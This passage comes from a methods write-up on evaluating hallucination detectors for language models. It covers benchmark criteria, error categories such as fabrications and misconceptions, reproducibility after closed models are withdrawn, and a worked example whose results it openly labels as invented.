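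Chen and colleagues want benchmarks to contain natural errors, test labels checked by people, long source documents, and training labels with realistic mistakes. They also want benchmarks to include both contradictions and unsupported additions, and to cover several models and domains. They insist on natural errors with good reason, since a classifier they trained scored an F1 of 99.6% on the errors that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval, but only 66% to 69% on natural ones. Their criteria cover the dataset, but not how to run or report a test on it.

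OpenHalDet covers how to run the test. Its detectors share the same answers and labels, so different prompts can't explain a difference between detectors. It conflicts with Chen and colleagues' list on human labels, which are hard to provide at this scale. The TriviaQA test set alone has 1,964 answers for a single model. A reasonable compromise is to let a judge label the training answers and have people label a smaller test set for the main comparison.

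The proposals also classify errors differently. OpenHalDet has one category for all false answers. Chen and colleagues distinguish contradictions of a document from additions it doesn't support. Kim and colleagues want separate results for persistent errors, errors that some rewording corrects, and expressed uncertainty. None of these schemes separates fabrications from misconceptions, so a report on that distinction also needs to label errors by content. People can assign the labels by checking whether an answer contains invented specifics or repeats a documented falsehood.

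Kim and colleagues' categories are worth reporting alongside the content label. Reports should also include the combined share of persistent errors and expressed uncertainty, because it depends much less on whether the model is allowed to decline. They should specify whether the detector rewords questions itself. If it does, it uses much the same information as the labels, which may make its score look better.

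Results on a fixed set of published answers are easy to check, but the models that generated those answers go out of date. Generating new answers keeps a benchmark current but changes the test. Researchers can report results on both a fixed set that others have used and new answers from a recent model.

### What remains when a closed model is withdrawn?

Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer query it, so they can reproduce only as much of the comparison as the original researchers' saved data allows.

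| Saved material | What others can still do |
|---|---|
| Answers, labels and detector scores | Recalculate AUROCs, intervals and paired tests; relabel the answers; test new detectors that read only the text |
| Extra samples of each answer | Test detectors based on agreement between samples |
| Token probabilities | Calculate perplexity |
| Replies to paraphrases | Check the re-elicitation labels, but not try new wordings |
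| Passages that a search returned | Repeat the checking step of a retrieval system, even if the web pages have changed |

They can't get new samples or a new confidence estimate, and a probe would still have to substitute an open-weight model's activations.

Chen and colleagues write that legal constraints prevent them from naming the commercial model behind part of TRIVIA+. They say only that it dates from 2024 and has more than 150 billion parameters. Others can test text-based detectors on the model's published answers, but they can't query the model, even if it is still on sale.

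A closed judge can also be withdrawn. If GPT-4o-mini were, OpenHalDet's existing labels would remain, but nobody could label a new model's answers the same way. Before switching judges, researchers should label the same few hundred answers with both the old judge and the new one, and report where the labels differ. The best protection against losing access to the tested model is to include at least one open-weight model in every comparison and publish a checksum that identifies the exact file.

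### A completed example

The following entries and results are illustrative. They describe an invented detector, a probe that reads one layer of an open-weight model.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 350 new questions of similar form, version 1.0, with identifiers, splits and answers in a public file |
| Model | 8 billion parameters, 16-bit weights, public checksum |
| Generation | Full prompt in the public file; the model may decline; greedy decoding |
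| Labels | Two people labelled all answers (kappa 0.80): 200 correct, 120 false, 30 abstentions left out of the scoring |
| Re-elicitation | Ten paraphrases per question; convergence curve from 30 paraphrases of 100 questions |
| Detector | Trained on 1,000 answers to other questions; layer, threshold and sign chosen on validation answers |
| Cost | No extra model calls; 5 milliseconds per answer on a named graphics processor |

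The threshold was set to give a false-alarm rate of 10% and gave 11% on the test set (22 of 200 correct answers). Each false answer is classified once by content and once by re-elicitation, so the first three rows add up to 120, as do the next two. The last column shows the detector's AUROC minus that of the text-only control, with an interval from a paired bootstrap.

The overall AUROC of 0.73 mostly reflects the detector's performance on fabrications. On misconceptions, its AUROC is lower than the control's and the interval includes chance, so an operator worried about popular myths would have no reason to use it.

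| False answers | Number (share) | AUROC (95% interval) | Recall | Text-only control | Length alone | Detector minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 60 (50%) | 0.85 (0.79–0.91) | 60% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35) |
| Misconceptions | 40 (33%) | 0.55 (0.45–0.65) | 15% | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.06) |
| Other false answers | 20 (17%) | 0.70 (0.57–0.83) | 30% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.32) |
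| Never correct under any wording | 60 (50%) | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) | 33% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Correct under some rewording | 60 (50%) | 0.76 (0.68–0.84) | 47% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) |
| All false answers | 120 (100%) | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) | 40% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.21) |
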